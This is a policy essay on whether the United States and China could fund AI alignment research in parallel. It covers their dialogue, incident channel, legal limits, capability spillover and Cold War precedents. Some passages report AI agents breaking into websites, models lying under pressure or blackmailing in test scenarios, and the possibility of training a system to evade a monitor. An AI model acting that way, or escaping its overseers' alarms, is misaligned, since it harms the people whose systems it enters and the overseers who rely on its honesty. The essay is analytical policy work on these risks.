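Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the expected 2026 capital spending of five American technology companies at more than $700 billion, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to that amount. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sets out what a frontier project by these countries would take, but adds that some readers will see his plan as proof that such a project could never work.

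For alignment research, though, a model somewhat behind the frontier whose workings researchers can inspect freely could be more useful than limited access to a better one. The partnership could then fail commercially and still produce good research, if its members kept paying for a model that few customers wanted.

Friendly states that pool their funding would also have to persuade the leading companies to use the results. Governments have some influence as customers. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and reliability matter more than price. If hospitals and power companies in a dozen countries bought only systems that used a proven safety method, American developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it.

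If a programme has a 50% chance of finding a useful method and the leading companies have a 10% chance of adopting it, the programme has a 5% chance of making frontier AI safer. More research money that increased the chance of discovery to 60% would raise that to 6%, while purchasing rules that increased the chance of adoption to 30% would raise it to 15%.

### Paying separately and trading results

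The proposal is for rivals to fund research in parallel. Hinton's national institutes would share methods for keeping AI under control. Belfield's last phase, agreements with adversaries, is mainly about reassurance. The partnership would notify a rival of large training runs and share risk assessments and test results with sensitive details removed. It would withhold its models and the technical knowledge needed to build them.

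The two lists could be combined. Each side might also report methods that failed, which would save the other from repeating the work and would probably reveal less than reporting a success. The governments would have to agree in advance on who decides what is too sensitive to share. Otherwise each security agency would remove whatever it liked, and the other side couldn't tell whether it was being cautious or cheating.

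Belfield would make the allied partnership the main channel to Beijing. Beijing could then deal with one body instead of ten governments, and inspectors would know where to go. But that body would exist partly to stay ahead of China, so Chinese officials might doubt what it told them. National safety institutes would be less threatening, and their staff could discuss technical details. A group of bridge powers could also receive reports from both sides and check them for completeness, if both sides trusted the group more than they trusted each other.

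It is hard to check that a rival spends what it claims. Relabelling is a risk here too, and equal budgets can fund different amounts of research, since $100 million hires more researchers in a country with lower salaries. A list of projects with named laboratories would be more informative than a budget total. Each side's scientists could visit some of the other's laboratories and try to reproduce their results.

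To monitor computing power, Belfield describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with other work. He discusses this as a way to catch secret training runs, but it could also show whether chips promised to safety researchers were in use. If a fifth of those chips were idle, 20 random challenges would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one idle chip. Inspectors would not learn what the busy chips were doing, so a dishonest government could use those chips to train a new weapon.

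Rivals can rely less on inspection if they exchange findings in small instalments. Suppose that in each round a country receives findings worth 1 and loses 0.3 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 0.7. A country that cheats gains 1 once, and its partner then ends the exchange. Sharing honestly is the better choice if each round has more than a 30% chance of being followed by another. If a country loses 0.8 by sharing, because its findings would help a rival's industry or army, that chance must exceed 80%. Exchanging sensitive research therefore requires a much more stable relationship than exchanging routine safety tests.

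Exchanging results works only if each side can withhold its findings when the other stops sharing. A government that publishes everything immediately cannot do this. The two countries could give each other the results first and publish them some months later, although other countries would then have to wait for safety methods they might need.

Parallel funding is also less vulnerable to a diplomatic crisis than pooled funding. When a partner leaves a pooled fund, projects with staff in both countries may collapse. Under parallel funding, each government can stop exchanging results and keep paying its own researchers. Until the exchange resumes, though, each country will repeat some of the other's work, and a method that would have made both safer may reach only one of them.

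## What Washington and Beijing say and have agreed

Rivals will fund alignment research in parallel only if each thinks the research is worthwhile. American and Chinese officials both say that people should stay in control of AI. So far they have agreed to discuss the risks, warn each other of serious incidents and compare ways of testing AI models. Neither government appears to have promised money for joint research or to match the other's spending.

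### How each government describes the danger

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. The signatories recognised that deliberate misuse of AI, or failures to keep it in line with human intent, could cause serious harm, and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI, but promised no money for it. The Biden administration, which signed for the United States, left office 14 months later.

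The Trump administration set out its view in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan described AI mainly as a race that the United States and its allies must win, and didn't discuss loss of control as a possible catastrophe. But it acknowledged that nobody fully understands how advanced models work, which makes them hard to trust where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on AI control, robustness, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). This is alignment research in the broad sense, so the administration may fund work to prevent loss of control even though it seldom talks about that risk. However, the programme would be national rather than joint, and the plan didn't specify a budget.

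The plan addressed misuse more directly. It called for government experts to test how much advanced models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for better screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. It also treated China as a threat, and proposed tightening chip controls, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

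Chinese regulators have been more explicit about loss of control. A national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first edition warned that a future AI system might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. The revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The committee also worried that AI could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction. It complained of countries that use export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain, almost certainly meaning the United States, which it did not name.

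The framework is technical guidance for developers and has no research budget. The Chinese government presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai three days after the American plan came out. The Chinese plan is addressed to other countries, and much of it is about helping poorer ones use AI. It calls for cooperation on assessing and managing risks, but it too sets aside no money for joint alignment research.

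Xi Jinping's remarks are better evidence of what the leadership thinks, though they are vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) gives the Chinese account of his meeting with Trump at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He wanted them to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and to keep it under human control.

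The clearest recent American statement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China. On 20 November he told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese" and dangerous. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His claim about the attacks was too broad, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on models made by OpenAI, an American company.

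| Source | Loss of control | Misuse | The other country as a threat | Money for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan, July 2025 | Only as models that people don't understand well enough to trust | Cyberattacks and weapons | China, by name | A national programme, with no sum |
| Chinese framework, 2024 and 2025 | Yes, explicitly | Crime and weapons | Indirectly, through export restrictions | No sum |
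| Chinese global plan, July 2025 | Only as a general aim of keeping AI controllable | In general terms | Not by name | No sum for joint research |
| Xi, September 2026 | Human control over AI | "Misuse and abuse" | Asks both sides to stop guarding against each other | None mentioned |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Human judgment in command of AI | Cyberattacks | Chinese models | None mentioned |

The two governments agree most on misuse and on the general idea of human control. Human control is easier to agree on because it can mean several things. An alignment researcher might mean that an AI system will not resist being switched off, while a general might mean that an officer approves each strike. A Communist Party official might mean that AI does nothing to weaken the party's authority. Research on preventing AI systems from resisting shutdown would not necessarily solve the other two problems,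 so the shared phrase does not show that both governments want the same research.

Bessent's complaint about Chinese models points to a more practical common interest. If criminals use models that Chinese companies release, more careful testing by those companies would make Americans safer, so it would serve Washington's interests even if it also helped China. Bessent concluded instead that the United States should stay ahead, but he also expects the two governments to exchange testing practices.

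### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

Fudan University, in Shanghai, traces the official talks on AI to a meeting between Xi and President Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. That meeting led to only one round of talks while Biden was in office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

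Biden and Xi reached one agreement when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy to accept, since it required no inspections or spending and neither leader wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Still, both governments put it in writing, which they have not done with some later understandings.

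The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, though AI was not prominent in the first official accounts of the visit. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), published on 15 May, lists planned exchanges in areas including military relations, public health, agriculture and tourism, but does not mention AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the visit in its full title as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

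Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. He said the two countries needed to work together both to develop AI and to govern it. The Communist Party's newspaper later called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (2026). Beijing therefore seems to want to cooperate on developing AI as well as on its dangers, while American officials have mostly wanted to discuss the dangers.

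By the summer the United States also wanted to discuss intellectual property. Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting it would top the agenda for the September summit, along with managing the risks of advanced models. A government that suspects its rival of copying its technology has a reason to be wary of joint research, even if it wants to talk about accidents. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that it would tighten its controls on China anyway. The new chip rules of 16 November fitted that prediction.

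### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first round took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held it under their existing arrangement for trade consultations. The ministry called it the first AI dialogue, presumably counting only those held under that arrangement, since the Geneva talks came two years earlier. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

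The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account of the agreement. As Berkowitz quotes it, the new dialogue would cover "risks and benefits related to SI", and there would be a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xi had also used the words "risks" and "benefits" at the White House, so the two governments at least describe the subject of the talks in the same way.

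The two governments' accounts differ in places. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua's English account of the next summit still had Xi talking about artificial intelligence. The name hardly matters, but the difference is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

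The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. On 28 September Guo said that China was willing to continue the dialogue with the United States but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A research fund run by the United Nations would therefore probably suit Beijing much better than Washington.

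Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

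A warning can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a company notices a dangerous incident 80% of the time, tells its own government about 70% of the incidents it notices, and the government passes on 60% of those. The other country would hear of about 34% of incidents. Much of what the channel needs is domestic law, because requiring companies to report every incident they notice would raise that share to 48% without any further agreement between the two governments.

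A government must also want to make the call. Suppose that admitting to an escaped AI agent would do it 2 units of harm through embarrassment, while a rival that discovered the agent and mistook it for an attack would do 50. Reporting is then the better choice if the chance of such a mistake is above 4%. If the report also reveals a weakness in the country's defences, raising the total harm from reporting to 10, the chance must be above 20%. Triolo likewise thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, though it could remain useful in tense periods.

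Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel should work better for accidents, because a government that planned an attack has no reason to be honest about it. The common interest is also weakest for deliberate attacks.

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described on 10 November comes closer to sharing alignment research than anything else the two sides have discussed, since both countries have to develop tests before they can compare them. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes him as saying that he set up the dialogue at Trump's direction. But Bessent did not say that either country would spend more on testing. Governments can exchange what their experts already know without paying for anything new, and may have little left to share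 after a few meetings.

The next round was due by November, and United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place, and neither government appears to have announced that it did or published any results. Experts told VOA beforehand that they had modest hopes for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks, which he called "the low-hanging fruit".

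Trade officials run the dialogue. Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly, and they meet often because the two countries always have trade to discuss. But a trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's department helped draft the latest controls on AI chips, and that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. The trade truce faces a deadline in January. The leaders still met three days after the new chip rules, so the talks have survived one such dispute.

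### What the leaders said at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. In it, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails, a new round of talks or research money.

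Trump said more, but he changed his emphasis with the audience. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summed up the two leaders' public difference that day. Yet Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimal guardrails. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece. After the summit he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The next day, at the White House, he announced the "joint guardrails".

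He had been reluctant in September to add any guardrails, so this was a real change in his stated position. It is harder to judge whether he would act on it, because KJZZ reports that nobody had said when the two sides would negotiate the guardrails or how they would apply them.

Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement, which concerned the military use of AI, but his wording varied. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would allow a human commander to start an operation and leave every later decision to machines.

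VOA reports that no written statement from the summit included the agreement, and Xinhua's account mentions only human control in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. The agreement is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but much less definite.

The American and Chinese militaries both have reasons to use more automation. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever AI recommends. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgment in American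 military decisions, but Congress has not passed them.

In the same interview, Frudd reports, Bessent said the AI race and the military rule were "two very different" matters, and that competition had nothing to do with keeping a human involved in a major operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he considered the agreement one of the trip's main achievements. People who think a common danger is enough to sustain joint funding want governments to separate cooperation from competition in this way. But Bessent was discussing a rule that costs nothing and gives China no technical help, whereas a joint research programme might cost money and help China technically.

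### Whether the agent incidents changed anything

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and at the Australian health data portal gave both governments recent examples of the danger. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, after the leaders had agreed in May to hold talks, but it may have influenced what the talks produced. The incident channel came two months after that break-in, and Triolo told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely reason to use the channel.

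The evidence for this influence is circumstantial. Xinhua's accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention either incident, and the White House wording that Berkowitz quotes refers only to incidents in general. A hotline also has an obvious Cold War precedent. The incidents probably made the channel easier to justify, but the two governments might well have set it up without them.

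Trump's change of tone in November has other possible explanations. KJZZ notes that he announced the joint guardrails while facing criticism over a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters in both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited construction of data centres. Sounding careful about AI would therefore help him politically at home, whatever he thinks of China's laboratories.

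Fox expected a frightening event to win support for alignment funding. These incidents tested that on a small scale, and if the two governments were responding to them, they did so with a way to warn each other. This makes sense as a first step, because a warning channel is cheap and can work within months, whereas research may take years to help. But it is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes an accident will lead directly to a joint fund. A much worse incident might have a different effect, although officials could also blame it on the other country's models, as Bessent already does with cyberattacks.

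### Shared terms without shared technology

Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed that the United States and China agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing the technology itself. This step would fit the talks as they stand.

Trump said he and Xi had not gone into definitions. Without them, two governments can promise to report a "serious incident" and mean different things by it. If they instead agreed to report, for example, any AI agent that entered another country's computers without permission and kept running for an hour after its operators tried to stop it, each could tell whether the other had kept its promise. They could also agree on a list of tests that a model should pass before release. They could do both without revealing how their models work.

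Realists should find little to object to in a shared definition, because it would not help a rival build better weapons. The negotiations could still be hard, because Beijing might want the list of risks to include content that threatens political stability, and Washington might want it to include the theft of American models. Each would be using a technical list to pursue a political complaint. The two sides could avoid this by starting with accidents that both would be embarrassed to cause.

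Shared terms would make parallel funding easier to arrange, because each government could check the other's projects against a common list of dangers and spot other work relabelled as alignment research. For example, the two governments might count research on detecting whether an agent is trying to avoid shutdown, but not research on making a chatbot's answers more accurate. Negotiating these terms would require less trust than a joint budget, and would show whether the two sides could agree on anything precise.

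### What the law allows

The agreement on scientific cooperation between the United States and China would be a poor basis for a joint fund, even if both governments wanted one. They first signed it in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and that December they renewed it for five years in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research and, according to the United States, does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The new version also strengthens provisions on researchers' safety and each side's equal access to data.

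Some alignment research might still qualify as basic. A mathematical proof about what a learning system can be made to do is further from a product than a method for controlling a commercial AI agent. But a cautious official could reject both because they concern AI. The agreement sets terms under which government agencies can cooperate but provides no money, so each agency has to find the funds. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes progress in the two countries' science and technology ties after the May summit as uneven.

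Since 2011 Congress has also used annual spending laws to bar NASA and the White House's science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China, unless Congress authorises it or the agency certifies that the work would not pass on sensitive technology. The rule is best known for keeping Chinese scientists out of NASA projects. The limit on the science office matters more for a joint AI fund, because that office would be a natural choice to coordinate the American side.

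The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars researchers from federal grants if they take part in what it calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes, which include many Chinese schemes to recruit scientists. Applicants must also disclose their foreign funding. These rules allow some work with Chinese colleagues, but they make it riskier for a university to put American and Chinese money into the same project, because a scientist who accepts a Chinese grant with the wrong conditions could become ineligible for an American one.

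American export controls generally do not apply to published research, so scientists in both countries can already read and build on each other's alignment papers. Unpublished details are harder to share if they concern controlled technology. Companies in China must also pass a government security review before they send "important" data abroad, and records of a serious AI incident might well count as important. Parallel funding with published results would therefore require much less legal work than a pooled fund.

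Congress could authorise a pooled fund and exempt it from these laws. But members would have to vote openly to spend American money alongside China's, and alignment funding would lose the low political risk that attracted Fox to it.

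## Whether alignment research can be shared without helping a rival

The law is only one obstacle to sharing alignment research. Before either government agreed, its security officials would ask whether the results would make the rival's AI more powerful. They should also ask whether sharing would make anyone safer, because a country that receives a safety method may use it to develop AI faster instead of more carefully.

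### Four ways that sharing could go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a state that works on AI safety with a rival, without claiming that the list is complete.

Joint research could improve both countries' AI, or it could mainly improve the rival's. Suppose the leading country's AI rates 100 on some scale and its rival's rates 80. Research that improves both by 10% takes them to 110 and 88. The leader is still ahead, but both countries now run more powerful and perhaps more dangerous systems. Research that teaches the rival something the leader already knew might instead take them to 100 and 90, which halves the lead without making the best system more powerful. The first outcome should worry a government more if it mainly fears loss of control, and the second if it mainly fears its rival.

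Cooperation could also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, researchers need to know the weak points of a country's networks, and a joint project might reveal them to the rival. Finally, cooperation could let someone do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software the two countries write together.

Cross-border research has advanced both the field and a rival before. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company. American companies also benefited from the laboratory, so it is hard to say which country gained more.

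### Why verification and protocols come out best

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
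| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Checking a claim does not improve the system, and the partners can limit the checks to facts they have agreed to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, sets similar limits. The planes may carry only approved sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country can inspect a plane before it takes off.

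Developing the checks is more dangerous than using them. Engineers who design a monitoring device for AI chips may need to know a lot about the chips, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its security works. A rival could also build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance later. The paper suggests developing the software in public and paying outsiders who find flaws in it. One branch of the work, formal verification, tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. It might reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about, although current methods cannot handle language models.

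Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident, protecting a model's weights or deciding when a risk is too high. They get the lowest rating on every count and are safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main difficulty is political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. Protocols also limit what a research fund could do with them, because recording existing knowledge does not produce a new way to control AI.

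Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, gets higher risk ratings because a rival could use it for other work. However, partners who share a computing centre are more likely to notice if this happens.

Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, are riskier to share than they look. To find a model's upper limit, testers must learn how to get its best performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Unlike tests for false or biased answers, tests of weapons knowledge require secret information. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could therefore be harmless or quite sensitive,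 depending on the tests.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on a conference with participants from 11 countries, is a little more hopeful. It lists some risk evaluations, verification mechanisms and risk-management standards as areas where rivals could cooperate, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The comparison is encouraging for companies but less so for rival states, because Boeing and Airbus do not expect to use their aircraft against each other. The list also cites Bucknall and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their ratings.

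These ratings are expert judgements, and nobody measured how much a rival gained. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and officials in Beijing might rate the same areas differently. The authors also chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters, which are probably easier than average. Even so, they rated no area worse than moderate, and they say governments need not avoid the two harder areas.

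### A safety method that made better products

The four areas do not include alignment research in the narrow sense. Such research is the most likely to cause capability spillover, an increase in what AI can do as a side effect of safety research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the better answer in each pair. The developers use these choices to train a scoring model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores.

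Training with human feedback appealed to safety researchers because people often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. It also made language models far more useful. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred answers from an OpenAI model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with human feedback, later that year.

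If Washington and Beijing had paid for this research together, each would have helped the other build better products, and probably better military software too. Either government could reasonably have refused for that reason. But the researchers published the method, and companies in both countries now use it. A joint project should therefore be judged by how much more a rival learns from it than it would have learned otherwise. If Chinese laboratories would have found a method by themselves a year later, the United States gives up only a year's advantage by sharing it.

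The case also shows that spillover is hard to predict. A grant panel would have to judge a method's commercial and military value before anyone had made it work.

### What the "safetywashing" research measured

One could try to settle the matter with data by checking whether tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chatbot models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether the models with higher scores also did better on safety tests. In the table, 100% would mean that the capability and safety rankings matched exactly, 0% that they were unrelated, and −100% that they were exactly reversed.

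| Safety test | A good score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
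| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the first three safety tests were barely distinguishable from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they studied were closely correlated with general capability, and warned that such tests make safetywashing easy.

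The study found that more capable models do better on certain tests. It did not measure whether work on the subjects of those tests makes models more capable, so it does not show that half of safety research helps a rival. Richer countries tend to have safer roads, but putting up crash barriers does not make a country rich. The study also covered only models from 2024 and earlier, and its "alignment" tests mostly measured whether people liked an answer, not whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Its dismissal of alignment theory as counterproductive therefore goes further than its data support.

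Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, which is the more useful lesson for a joint fund. If a safety score rises whenever a model gets bigger, an applicant can promise to raise it through ordinary AI development. The fund would then pay for the research a rival would most like to have. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who creates a safety test also report its correlation with capability, and a fund could require applicants to do this.

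Later work supports the idea that some kinds of safety can be separated from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models under pressure to say something false, for instance in a misleading press statement, and also asked them about the same fact neutrally. A model counted as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted the belief it gave when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't a fully independent check. But the result suggests that companies will not get honesty just by building bigger models, and that a rival would gain less ability from research on honesty than from research on accuracy.

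*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern among models released in 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 60%). They were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%), but this correlation weakened to −16% when the researchers included more models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. Because these correlations depend heavily on which models a study includes, a fund should not use them to choose projects automatically.

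The same audit found that models with similar knowledge could behave very differently. Mistral-Large and Amazon's Nova-Lite scored 44% and 42% on a graduate-level science test. When given harmful tasks, Mistral-Large met about 76% of the criteria for completing them, and Nova-Lite about 24%. The audit does not establish what caused the differences, but they may come partly from safety methods that do more than make a model smarter.

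### Where this leaves core alignment research

Bucknall and colleagues rated four research areas against four risks, but nobody has done the same for most of the research a Global Alignment Fund would pay for. Applying the four risks to that research gives mixed results.

Research on monitoring AI systems looks fairly safe to share. An alarm that sounds when an agent tries to copy itself makes the agent safer to use but no better at its job. Bucknall and colleagues think that testing such alarms carries less risk than testing the models themselves. A country might still keep some details secret, because someone who knows exactly how an alarm works may be able to train a system to avoid triggering it.

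Research on resisting jailbreaks also seems to add little to a model's raw ability, judging by the 2024 correlations. Joint work could still reveal which attacks succeed against a country's own models. Partners could reduce that risk by testing a published model that neither government depends on.

Methods for training AI to pursue the right goals are harder to share, because they could make a rival's military AI more dependable. They could also be the most important safety research, since an agent that reliably does what its operators intend needs less oversight. A fund that refused to pay for anything useful to a rival's army might therefore have to exclude much of alignment research.

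Theoretical work is easier to share for now. A proof about how learning systems behave may take years to affect any product, and scientists usually publish such proofs anyway. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. A joint fund for more of this work would reveal little that the two countries don't already publish, but the results might come too late to help with the next generation of AI.

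The two governments could therefore share research on monitoring, verification and theory, while each funds its own work on training methods that might strengthen the other. This would exclude much of what Fox wanted his fund to support. Each country would also have to decide whether to give the other a training method once it existed. A government might do so if it thought the rival's uncontrolled systems were more dangerous than better-controlled ones would be.

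### Two Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons, and sometimes they shared.

Permissive Action Links, the locks whose basic designs Washington gave to Moscow, began as a way to control American weapons in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the United States wanted them to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In June 1962, President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying such devices for all its nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Washington was therefore offering the Soviet Union a kind of device it was also buying for its own weapons.

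The American armed forces were less enthusiastic because they worried that a lock might fail in a crisis and leave them with a weapon they couldn't fire. Safety equipment that its owner fears will get in the way is unlikely to give a rival a military advantage, so the locks were easier to give away.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over how to measure underground nuclear explosions. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. That August, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to help measure an American explosion, and in September American scientists did the same at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. One technique measured the size of an explosion by how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new verification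 rules. Bucknall and colleagues credit such joint work with helping to advance arms control agreements.

| | Nuclear locks | Joint Verification Experiment | Alignment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sharing protects the country that shares | A Soviet weapon is less likely to go off without orders | Each side can check that the other respects a limit | A rival's AI is less likely to escape control |
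| Whether the rival grows stronger | Hardly, since a lock makes a bomb no more powerful | Hardly, since measuring a bomb does not improve it | Possibly, if the method makes AI more useful |
| Whether sharing reveals secrets | Little, because early designs were simple | Little, if visitors measure only the size of the explosion | Little for general principles, but more for methods that depend on a particular model |
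| Whether the method works | Engineers could test the lock | Scientists could compare their measurements | Nobody has a proven method for AI much more capable than people |
| Who has the knowledge | Governments | Governments | Mostly companies and universities |

The locks most resemble safeguards that developers can add to an AI system after training, such as a monitor that blocks an agent from copying itself. They are a poor guide to training methods, which change the system itself. The experiment most resembles work on measuring how much computing power a country uses. It is less helpful for measuring alignment, because no instrument measures how well an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions.

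The experiment also supported an existing treaty, and both governments knew which number to measure. Washington and Beijing have not agreed to any limit on AI that their scientists could verify. They could develop the tools first and hope to negotiate a limit later, as the scientists who met in Venice proposed, but officials may find it harder to justify letting foreign experts near sensitive equipment without the prospect of a treaty.

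Neither case involved a pooled fund. The Americans paid for their own locks and gave away an idea, and in 1988 each country opened its own test site to the other. Both are therefore better precedents for exchanging results than for sharing a budget. RAND adds that the history of the locks shows how early contact between technical experts can make later cooperation possible. This supports starting small exchanges now, even if neither government has a finished method to offer.

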